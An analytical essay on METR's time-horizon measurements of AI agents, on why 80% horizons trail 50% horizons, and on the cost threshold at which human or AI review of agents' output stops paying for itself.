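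Cotra thinks dividing a large project into separate tickets for agents probably won't work fully. People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that a list of tickets can't capture, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that sense might take two months. She still expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to document far more than human teams do. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A divisible project would count as short on that scale, and the charted trend would rise less steeply.

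### What could slow the trend

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, suggests that horizons have grown faster since 2024 because AI companies rapidly expanded this training, and that the effect will run out.

The argument depends on the share of training computation that reinforcement learning uses. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises a company's total training computation by only 9% if the share starts at 1%, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. Once the share is that large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as training computation as a whole, which the post estimates grows three to four times a year. Horizons grew at about that rate when they were doubling every seven months, so the post predicts that their growth will return to it in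 2026 or 2027.

A commenter on the post saw early signs of this in the 80% horizon, which seemed to have returned to its older slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Spending also has a limit, since the post estimates that continued growth in computation would cost trillions of dollars after 2030.

The November measurements count against the early version of this forecast, since the 50% horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt's analysis also weakens the premise. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning by August 2025, but he saw only somewhat faster progress, with no very large jumps. If the expansion brought only a moderate gain, its end should cause only a moderate slowdown. According to the post, companies also gained about two extra years of ordinary progress without raising their computing costs any faster, and a company that has found one such method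 may find another. These points don't refute the argument, because the period forecast for the slowdown runs to the end of 2027.

Running costs could slow growth too. The post cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that recent gains have come mainly from letting models use more computation while they work. If so, running costs rise faster than task length. METR's chart would not show this, because METR checks that each model had enough computation for its tasks and does not adjust the horizon for cost.

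Agents start from a low price, so their costs can rise faster than a person's for some time before they become more expensive. As an invented example, suppose an agent spends $20 on a task that takes a person 8 hours, and its cost quadruples each time task length doubles. A person at $50 an hour would charge $400 for that task. The agent's cost matches the person's only when the task takes a person 160 hours, at $8,000. If the agent's cost merely doubled with task length, it would always be cheaper. Rising costs would therefore stop the use of agents on long tasks only if they rose much faster than task length. Cheaper computation would increase the task length at which the two costs match.

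### What could speed it up

AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems, so progress could accelerate. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR, which took no payment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

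METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

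METR then had to estimate how much of the speed-up was due to AI, since a company can also speed up by buying computers or hiring. It guessed perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues derive. They estimate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the 80% time horizon fell behind the scenario's graph.

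Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also cites METR's conclusion that its staff observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Some forecasters had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

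The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, but research requires judgment too. In METR's November update, agents designed new evaluations of AI models, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. If people still have to choose the research directions, that will limit how much faster coding can speed up research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research than benchmarks suggest. However, METR found the speed-up in Anthropic's overall progress, which already includes any delays caused by human judgment.

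So far the reported time horizons do not show the speed-up. If horizons grew in step with the index, the 89-day doubling time on METR's January suite would shorten to about 64 days at 1.4 times the pace and 47 days at 1.9 times. The November figure was about 110 days. Both results can be right, because an average over several years responds slowly to a recent change and Anthropic's index includes unreleased models. New measurements could show fairly soon whether horizons are speeding up. If a 40-hour horizon doubled every 64 days, it would pass 400 hours by late June 2027, compared with 160 hours at the reported rate.

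## Why is the 80% horizon so much shorter than the 50% horizon?

Most of the forecasts above concern the 50% horizon, which isn't enough to predict when people could stop reviewing agents' work. For recent models, the 80% horizon has been between a fifth and a tenth as long as the 50% horizon. The larger this gap, the longer agents take to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

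### The horizon ratio and the delay it implies

The horizon ratio is 2^(1.386/b), where b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time human task time doubles, and 1.386 is ln 4, the log-odds at a success rate of 80%. The number of doublings between the two horizons is therefore:

log₂(horizon ratio) = ln 4 / b

The same reasoning works for any success rate. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, and ln 99 is 4.595, or 3.3 times ln 4. If the 80% horizon is two doublings below the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 6.6 doublings below it.

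For example, tdko gives GPT-5's August 2025 horizons as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long, a difference of 2.45 doublings, so b is about 0.57. With that value, the 99% horizon is 8.1 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about half a minute.

For Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, METR's March note gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and other figures in the note imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The table adds OpenAI's o3, for which tdko also gives both horizons.

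| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio | b | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.63 | 35 seconds |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.57 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 | 0.41 | 19 seconds |

METR measured o3 and GPT-5 on its original suite and Opus 4.6 on the enlarged one, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the last column is hard to believe, because the implied 99% horizon nearly halved while the 50% horizon grew almost eightfold. That would mean newer models had become less reliable on very short tasks.

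The ratio also gives a delay in calendar time. If it stays constant, the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon and reaches the present 50% horizon after log₂(ratio) doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time D gives the delay:

delay = D · log₂(horizon ratio)

| Horizon ratio | Doublings | Delay if D is 3.6 months | Delay if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (GPT-5) | 2.45 | 9 months | 17 months |
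| 10 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |

For one-hour tasks, agents took roughly ten months to a year to go from a 50% success rate to 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025. GPT-5.2 had an 80% horizon of 55 minutes that December, and Opus 4.6's 80% horizon passed an hour in February 2026.

### A constant chance of failure

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model that offers an explanation. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing, called the hazard, during every minute that a person would need for the task. One rationale, according to Forethought's version of the essay, is that a task is a series of steps, and failing at any of them can end the attempt.

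A constant hazard makes success fall exponentially, as the number of atoms does in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon H₅₀ is the agent's half-life:

p(t) = 2^(−t / H₅₀)

GPT-5's hazard would be about 0.5% per minute of human task time. The agent would complete half of 137-minute tasks, a quarter of 274-minute tasks and an eighth of 411-minute tasks. Getting through the first two hours of a long task would not improve its chances in the next two.

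Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon that is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, so the horizon ratio is 3.1 for every agent. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, its 99% horizon is two minutes, which is four times the logistic estimate.

All three ratios in the first table are above 3.1. GPT-5 should have had an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and METR measured 25. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since concluded that the hazard probably isn't constant, citing a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter, κ, to the constant-hazard model:

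p(t) = 2^(−(t / H₅₀)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as Ord first assumed. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so the agent does worse than it would under a constant hazard on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and better on longer ones. The 50% horizon is 3.1^(1/κ) times as long as the 80% horizon.

According to *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, Hamilton's κ is about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, which makes their 50% horizon 6.6 to 3.5 times as long as their 80% horizon. For people, κ is about 0.37 and the ratio is 21, so a large gap between the two horizons is not unique to AI. Hamilton also found no relation between κ and model size. Larger models had a lower hazard, but their curves had the same shape and therefore the same horizon ratio.

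The next table applies the three models to GPT-5. The Weibull column uses κ = 0.67, the value that reproduces both of GPT-5's measured horizons.

| Success rate | Logistic | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
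| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 20% | 12.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 8.1 hours |

The logistic and Weibull curves predict METR's data about equally well. For its March note, METR tested them by removing one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. The two curves give nearly the same horizon at 90% success, but their horizons differ by a factor of two at 99%.

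A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard fall even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works. This is because METR scores only whether a run succeeded, so the hazard has to be estimated by comparing tasks of different lengths. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of failing per minute on half of its tasks and a constant 0.1% chance on the other half. The average hazard starts at 1.05%. After 100 minutes the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so most of the tasks still going are easy, and the average hazard has fallen by two-thirds to 0.34%.

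### Failures cluster by task

Repeated runs of the same task show that such mixtures are common. For example, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never completed another third. If every run of those tasks had a 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian used all of METR's public results to measure how often a model's repeated runs on the same task either all succeed or all fail. If METR's fitted curve were right and each run were independent, this would happen in about 60% of the sets of runs, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. In the data, it happened in 83%.

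Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, which explains much of the gap between the two horizons. At the 50% horizon, many tasks are beyond the agent, while others of the same length are easy for it. To raise the success rate to 80%, a forecaster has to shorten the tasks until only about a fifth are beyond the agent. Because difficulty varies so much, the tasks have to be far shorter to reach that point.

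Errors in the recorded human times widen the gap further. If a two-hour task is recorded as a 30-minute task, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task and flattens the curve. METR's March note estimates that removing such errors would lengthen 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, with a plausible range from no change to 50%.

### Could the published 80% horizons be ten times too long?

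In a February 2026 reanalysis, which Nguyen and Fithian list among the statistical critiques of METR's chart, Jonas Moss disputes which tasks the 80% refers to. It could mean that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or that the agent's success rate averages 80% over all tasks of that length, including the unusually hard ones. Someone who plans to hand over tasks of mixed difficulty needs the average over all tasks.

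Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, and at a certain length it completes tasks of average difficulty 80% of the time. If half the tasks of that length are as hard as typical tasks 4.7 times longer, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks 4.7 times shorter, the agent completes 46% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones, or about 70% overall. At its 50% horizon, the same calculation gives 18% and 82%, which still averages 50%. Variation in difficulty therefore shortens the 80% horizon without changing the 50% horizon.

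METR's original paper estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. Moss's model puts it at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 48 seconds for all tasks together.

A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because METR fits it to the results of all tasks at each length. A statistician who has worked with METR built a similar model using Moss's definition and obtained 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. The statistician guessed that Moss had counted errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, which would exaggerate the spread.

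These replies are persuasive, and METR's own checks also suggest an error much smaller than tenfold. Fitting alternative curves lengthens the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Using only the private tasks shortens most of them; Opus 4.6's drops from about 70 minutes to about 51. The published 80% horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is especially sensitive because it falls in the range where difficulty barely rises with task length.

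Even if Moss is right, the effect on a forecast is limited, because an error in the level of the 80% horizon adds a fixed number of doublings. When Moss extrapolated to an 80% horizon of 125 years, the stricter definition delayed the forecast date by about 0.9 years if growth accelerates and 1.7 years if it stays exponential.

### Is the gap closing?

If newer agents were becoming more consistent, their success curves would grow steeper and the 80% horizon would move closer to the 50% horizon. METR says that the two trends are very similar, which implies a roughly constant ratio between the two horizons. But the ratios calculated above rise from 4.6 to 10, and some forum readers thought METR's 2026 figures broke from an earlier pattern in which the two horizons rose together.

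The apparent widening of the gap between the two horizons may come from the way METR fits the curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% reduces the likelihood of the curve by a factor of 1,000, while a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 90% reduces it by a factor of 10. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

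Failures on long tasks limit this effect for weaker models, but the January suite has too few long tasks to limit it for a model like Opus 4.6. The distortion is therefore largest for the best models, so the measured ratio would grow as models improved even if the true ratio stayed the same.

For its March note, METR tested whether models need separate slopes. It fitted one version of the curve with a different b for each model and another with a single b shared by all models. The shared-slope version predicted results on held-out task families better than any other curve METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better on 11.

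If all models share the same slope, they also share the same ratio of 50% horizon to 80% horizon. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 then has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. Correcting for errors in task times brings the other curves to a similar result, with Opus 4.6's ratio between 5.0 and 6.0 on the full suite for the four curves where METR gives both horizons.

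The success of the shared slope shows that, with this many tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The models' true slopes may still differ, and even small differences matter. Lowering b by 10% from GPT-5's value raises the ratio between the two horizons from 5.5 to 6.6. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, looks for a trend in the slopes themselves. Across all companies, the trend was statistically significant only once the data included Claude Opus 4.5. The post calls the trend noisy and favors extrapolating the time horizon directly.

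The best assumption for a forecast is therefore that the 50% horizon will stay 5 to 6 times as long as the 80% horizon, with a ratio of 10 as a pessimistic alternative. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 8 hours at a ratio of 5.2, and 4 hours at a ratio of 10. If the ratio fell from 5.5 to Ord's 3.1, agents would reach a given 80% horizon only three months earlier, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

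### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

The choice of slope matters much more at 99% than at 80%. Fitting a separate slope for each model gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, while a shared slope gives about 2 minutes, even though both estimates use the same runs and logistic formula. The gap is this large because the 99% horizon is 3.3 times as many doublings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with that distance.

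Measuring the success rate directly would avoid this extrapolation, but it requires many tasks. On 300 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 99% fails 3 on average, and an agent with a rate of 98% fails 6. The second agent fails twice as often, but chance alone often produces a difference that large. Running each task six times provides little more information than running it once, because the runs usually all succeed or all fail.

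Faulty tasks are another obstacle. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program or misleading instructions, a perfect agent scores 99%. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them.

The curve may also be wrong near 100%. Under the logistic formula, success approaches certainty as tasks become shorter, but people slip even on trivial tasks. METR's March note cites research on human reliability that puts the failure rate on such tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, so METR tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%. With GPT-5's other values unchanged, that ceiling would cut its implied 99% horizon from 29 seconds to about 12. An agent that fails 1 in 100 tasks, however short they are, never exceeds 99% success and may have no 99% horizon.

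METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so alike. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't give the 99% horizon's current length. With GPT-5's slope, an agent's 99% horizon would reach its present 50% horizon after 8.1 doublings, or 29 months at 3.6 months each. With Opus 4.6's slope, it would take 11.2 doublings, or 40 months. The difference in slope alone therefore makes a forecast for 99% success uncertain by almost a year.

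### Retrying, and choosing what to release

If failures were independent, retrying would easily make an agent reliable. An agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 88% of the time. But failures cluster on certain tasks, which removes most of this benefit. Suppose an agent, roughly like GPT-5 near its 50% horizon, always succeeds at a third of its tasks, never succeeds at another third and has an even chance on the rest. It would succeed at least once in three attempts on only about 63% of tasks.

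| Attempts per task | At least one success, independent runs | At least one success, clustered failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |

This agent can't get above 67%, however often it tries. Retrying also helps only if there is a way to recognise the successful attempt. Sometimes a program can test the results, but otherwise a person has to compare the attempts, so the agent still needs human review. Agreement between attempts is weak evidence of success, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

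Switching to a different model may help with tasks that the first one never completes. But METR wrote in its January note that the performance of different models is correlated, so a second model will often fail at the same tasks.

However, clustering helps when a supervisor decides which tasks to release from review. Of 90 tasks near its 50% horizon, the agent completes only 45 on average, but 30 would be safe to release. The supervisor has to recognise those 30 in advance. The next table assumes that the supervisor correctly releases 27 of them. It varies how many of the other 60 the supervisor releases by mistake, split equally between tasks the agent never completes and tasks it completes half the time.

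| Other tasks released by mistake | Total released | Success rate among released tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 27 | 100% |
| 3 of 60 | 30 | 93% |
| 6 of 60 | 33 | 86% |
| 12 of 60 | 39 | 77% |

Even if a supervisor wrongly releases one in ten of the other tasks, an agent that averages 50% succeeds on 86% of the released tasks. Without selection, an agent would need a 50% horizon about nine times as long to reach 86% on tasks of this length, assuming the shared slope. That is more than eleven months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

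Recurring work is the easiest to sort in this way because the supervisor can keep a record of it. If an agent prepares the same kind of monthly report for every branch of a company, the supervisor can check the first few hundred for errors. An agent that fails one time in ten has only a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right, so 30 straight successes are good evidence that it fails less often. Showing that it fails less than one time in a hundred takes about 300 successes in a row.

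An agent's past success on recurring reports is good evidence that it can handle the next branch's report only if the past reports differed from one another as much as future ones will. A one-off project has no such record, so its supervisor has to judge from its description whether the agent can do it, and may have only the average success rate for tasks of that length to go on. People could therefore reasonably stop reviewing recurring work well before they stop reviewing one-off projects that would take a human just as long.

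## How reliable must an agent be before review stops paying?

The success rate at which a supervisor should stop reviewing an agent's work depends on what a review costs, how many failures it catches and how much damage an uncaught failure does. Neither 50% nor 80% is a natural threshold, but a supervisor can calculate the right one from those three numbers.

### The review-cost inequality

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. A review costs r and catches a failure with probability d. An uncaught failure causes a loss L, over and above the cost of correcting a failure that the reviewer catches. The expected cost per task is:

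Without review: (1 − p) · L

With review: r + (1 − p) · (1 − d) · L

Review is therefore the cheaper policy while

(1 − p) · d · L > r

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. Review costs more than it saves once the success rate exceeds 1 − r / (d · L). The table shows this threshold for a review that costs $50 and catches 80% of failures.

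| Loss from an uncaught failure | Review stops paying above | Successes in a row needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $125 | 50% | 5 |
| $200 | 69% | 8 |
| $312.50 | 80% | 14 |
| $5,000 | 98.75% | about 240 |
| $1 million | 99.994% | about 48,000 |

The familiar 50% and 80% success thresholds are right only when a failure costs $125 and $312.50, respectively. If a failure costs less than $62.50, review always costs more than it saves, however bad the agent is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same condition for software that reads figures from documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field because errors cost more in some fields than in others.

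The last column uses a rule of thumb from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) that it takes about 3/q successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below q. If a failure would cost $1 million, the supervisor would have to review 48,000 results, which at $50 each would cost $2.4 million. If those reviews miss a fifth of failures, the supervisor needs 60,000 reviews. For such tasks, a supervisor can calculate the threshold but can hardly ever show that an agent has reached it.

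The inequality has a precedent in manufacturing. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for when a factory should inspect the parts it buys. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the loss when a defective part enters production, and none if the share is lower. The agent inequality is the same rule when review catches every failure.

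The cheapest policy is to review either all of an agent's outputs or none of them, because each review costs the same and prevents the same expected loss. According to Baudin (2017), Deming considered inspecting only a sample a waste of money that guaranteed "some customers will get defective products". SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) notes that this all-or-none rule rests on four assumptions. The rule also requires a stable process, which an agent does not provide if its developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

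### What a review costs

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a measured value for r. Professionals from 44 occupations judged AI work on tasks from their own fields. On a subset of 220 tasks, doing the work took an expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361, while judging a deliverable took 109 minutes and cost $86. Review therefore took 27% as long as the work. The experts were ranking unlabelled deliverables, so this is only a rough guide to how long a supervisor's review would take. Lijo points out that at this rate, an expert who reviews everything would be only 3.7 times faster, even with an instant and perfect agent.

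If review keeps taking 27% of human task time, its cost grows with task length. The effect on the threshold depends on whether losses from failures grow too. The next table assumes a reviewer who costs $50 an hour and catches 80% of failures. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a horizon ratio of 5.2, it also shows how many more times the horizon would have to double before review stopped paying.

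| Human task time | Review cost | Threshold if the loss is always $5,000 | Doublings needed | Threshold if the loss is $625 per hour of task time | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $13.50 | 99.7% | 4.4 | 97.3% | 0.8 |
| 8 hours | $108 | 97.3% | 3.8 | 97.3% | 3.8 |
| 40 hours | $540 | 86.5% | 3.2 | 97.3% | 6.1 |

If the loss is the same for tasks of any length, the agent is closer to the threshold on week-long tasks than on one-hour tasks, because a week's work is expensive to review. But it is closer on one-hour tasks if the loss grows in proportion to task length. This second assumption is probably more accurate for most work, since longer projects usually have more depending on them. The 99.7% figure also relies on a part of the success curve that nobody can measure.

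Agents may be making each review longer as well. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers. In teams that used AI heavily, review time per pull request (a proposed change to shared code) rose by 91%, though larger pull requests may explain part of that. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

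A randomised trial in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found a smaller effect. Showing reviewers AI-written patches lengthened review by 5.5% because engineers felt obliged to check the patches too. The increase disappeared when the team collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen.

A 91% rise would take the cost of a review, r, from about $50 to $95. For a $5,000 loss, the success rate above which review stops paying would fall from 98.75% to 97.6%. A queue raises r further, because each check delays all the work waiting behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay and finds that the longer the queue, the riskier a draft must look before it is worth checking. A company with too few reviewers may therefore rationally release work that a less busy company would check.

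### How many failures people catch

The assumption that reviewers catch 80% of failures is generous for defects that leave no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write Python functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

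Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, so professional reviewers who know the code might do better than this 39% average.

If d is 39%, the threshold for a $5,000 loss falls from 98.75% to 97.5%. A worse reviewer therefore lowers the success rate at which review stops paying, even though the agent is no safer. At 97.5%, unreviewed failures still cost about $125 per task on average. A company that finds this too much needs better review, because passing the threshold means only that its existing review costs more than it saves.

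Reviewers also reject good work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three software projects reassessed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. If a review rejects good work with probability f and redoing the work costs c, review pays only while (1 − p) · d · L > r + p · f · c. With f at 32% and c at $100, the threshold for a $5,000 loss drops to 98.0%. Some of those rejections were probably reasonable, so 32% is a high value for f.

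Reviewers can also choose how long to look. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an existing defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. For an agent with failure rate q, the best checking time is κ · ln(q/q†), where the break-even failure rate q† is κ divided by the net loss from an uncaught defect, in minutes. If κ is 5 minutes and the net loss is 590 minutes, q† is 0.85%.

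A reviewer should spend 11.5 minutes checking the work of an agent that fails 8.5% of the time, and no time checking the work of one that fails 0.85% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of results contain an uncaught failure. Until agents are reliable enough to go unreviewed, improving them shortens review but does not reduce the share of results with an uncaught failure.

### Tests and proof checkers

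Automated checks can replace much of human review by removing failures before a person reviews the results. Suppose each undetected failure loses $5,000, tests catch 80% of an agent's failures at negligible cost, and only results that pass go forward. If the agent succeeds just over 94% of the time, about 1.25% of the results that pass are failures, and human review stops paying. Without tests, the agent would need a 98.75% success rate to reach that point. With tests that catch only half of its failures, it would need 97.5%.

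Researchers disagree about how much real tests catch. METR had maintainers review AI patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the patches. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, and maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style. Shen and colleagues cite a lower figure for functional errors, from a project that wrote stricter tests for the same benchmark. About a fifth of the leading agents' patches that had passed the original tests failed the stricter ones.

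A proof checker gives a stronger guarantee, but only for the property someone wrote down. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) made a defective version of each of 12 small verified programs. The checker accepted all 24 programs because the properties it checked did not rule out the defects. An expert who already knew the proposed defects needed about five minutes to examine each pair.

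People therefore spend their time on the specification, which states what the program must do, instead of on checking the result. This saves a lot of time if one specification covers many tasks, but not if the task is a one-off. For example, if a person spent eight hours on the rules for a payroll calculation and agents then rewrote the program fifty times to meet them, each rewrite would take less than ten minutes of human time.

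### AI reviewers

AI review costs so little that it can still be worthwhile when an agent is too reliable to justify human review. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past code changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, for about $3 and ten minutes per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, scored 47.7%. If each failure by the agent would lose $5,000, review at the best reviewer's price and detection rate saves more than it costs until the agent succeeds 99.9% of the time.

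Bug detection was worse where mistakes are likely to cost more. It fell by up to 25.5% on code from two large company repositories, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Larger changes were also harder to review, which matters if longer tasks produce larger changes.

Shen and colleagues found lower detection rates on patches that had already passed one set of tests, which had removed the obvious failures and left the subtle ones. Every AI reviewer they tried accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, at a cost of $0.002 to $0.12 per review. But 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong may have failed only because the tests were too strict, so the true acceptance rate for wrong patches could be much lower.

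A person who reviews code after an AI has reviewed it catches a smaller share of the bugs that remain. In Yang and colleagues' data, people caught half of all the bugs before the code was merged, a share set by how the benchmark was built. People and the best AI together caught 82.1%. People therefore caught only about 36% of the bugs that the AI missed.

The bigger uncertainty is whether an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adds that higher accuracy does not necessarily make AI judges' errors more independent.

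In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), four AI reviewers each tried five times to find a bug in each of five functions that depended on specialist rules. All four found the bug in an electricity tariff every time. Only one found the bug in an aviation fuel rule, and none found the bug in a medical coding rule. Executable specifications, written by someone who knew the rules, caught all five bugs.

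The threshold is higher when an AI reviewer shares the agent's mistakes. If the reviewer catches 72% of the agent's failures, human review of the rest stops paying at a success rate of 95.7% when a failure costs $5,000. If it catches only 36%, because it makes many of the same mistakes as the agent, the threshold rises to 98.1%. A developer who tests an AI reviewer on bugs written by people may therefore overestimate how well it will check an agent built on a similar model.

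### Failures that are hard to undo or to notice

L depends heavily on whether someone can reverse a failure in time. Suppose an error costs $100 to undo if someone notices it within a day and $5,000 otherwise. If monitoring catches 90% of errors within a day, the average loss is $590 and the threshold falls from 98.75% to 89.4%. Backups and delayed execution can therefore help make unsupervised deployment viable as much as a considerably more reliable agent would.

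Failures that people notice late cost more, and they also make the agent's record look too good. If a company has recorded failures in 1% of results but has yet to discover a third of all failures, the true rate is 1.5%. If each failure loses $5,000, the company would stop review at the recorded rate but keep it at the true one. A reviewer's acceptance is a poor substitute for a long record. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes by agents, which found that acceptance is a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

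Severe failures may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 users rated kinds of agent failure, and the kinds they rated as more severe were also those they rated as harder to notice. If so, multiplying the average detection rate by the average loss overstates the value of review. Suppose nine failures in ten cost $100 and reviewers catch 85% of them, while the tenth costs $49,100 and reviewers catch 35%. The averages are still 80% and $5,000, but review now prevents an average loss of about $1,800 per failure instead of $4,000. The threshold falls to 97.2% because reviewers miss most of the expensive failures.

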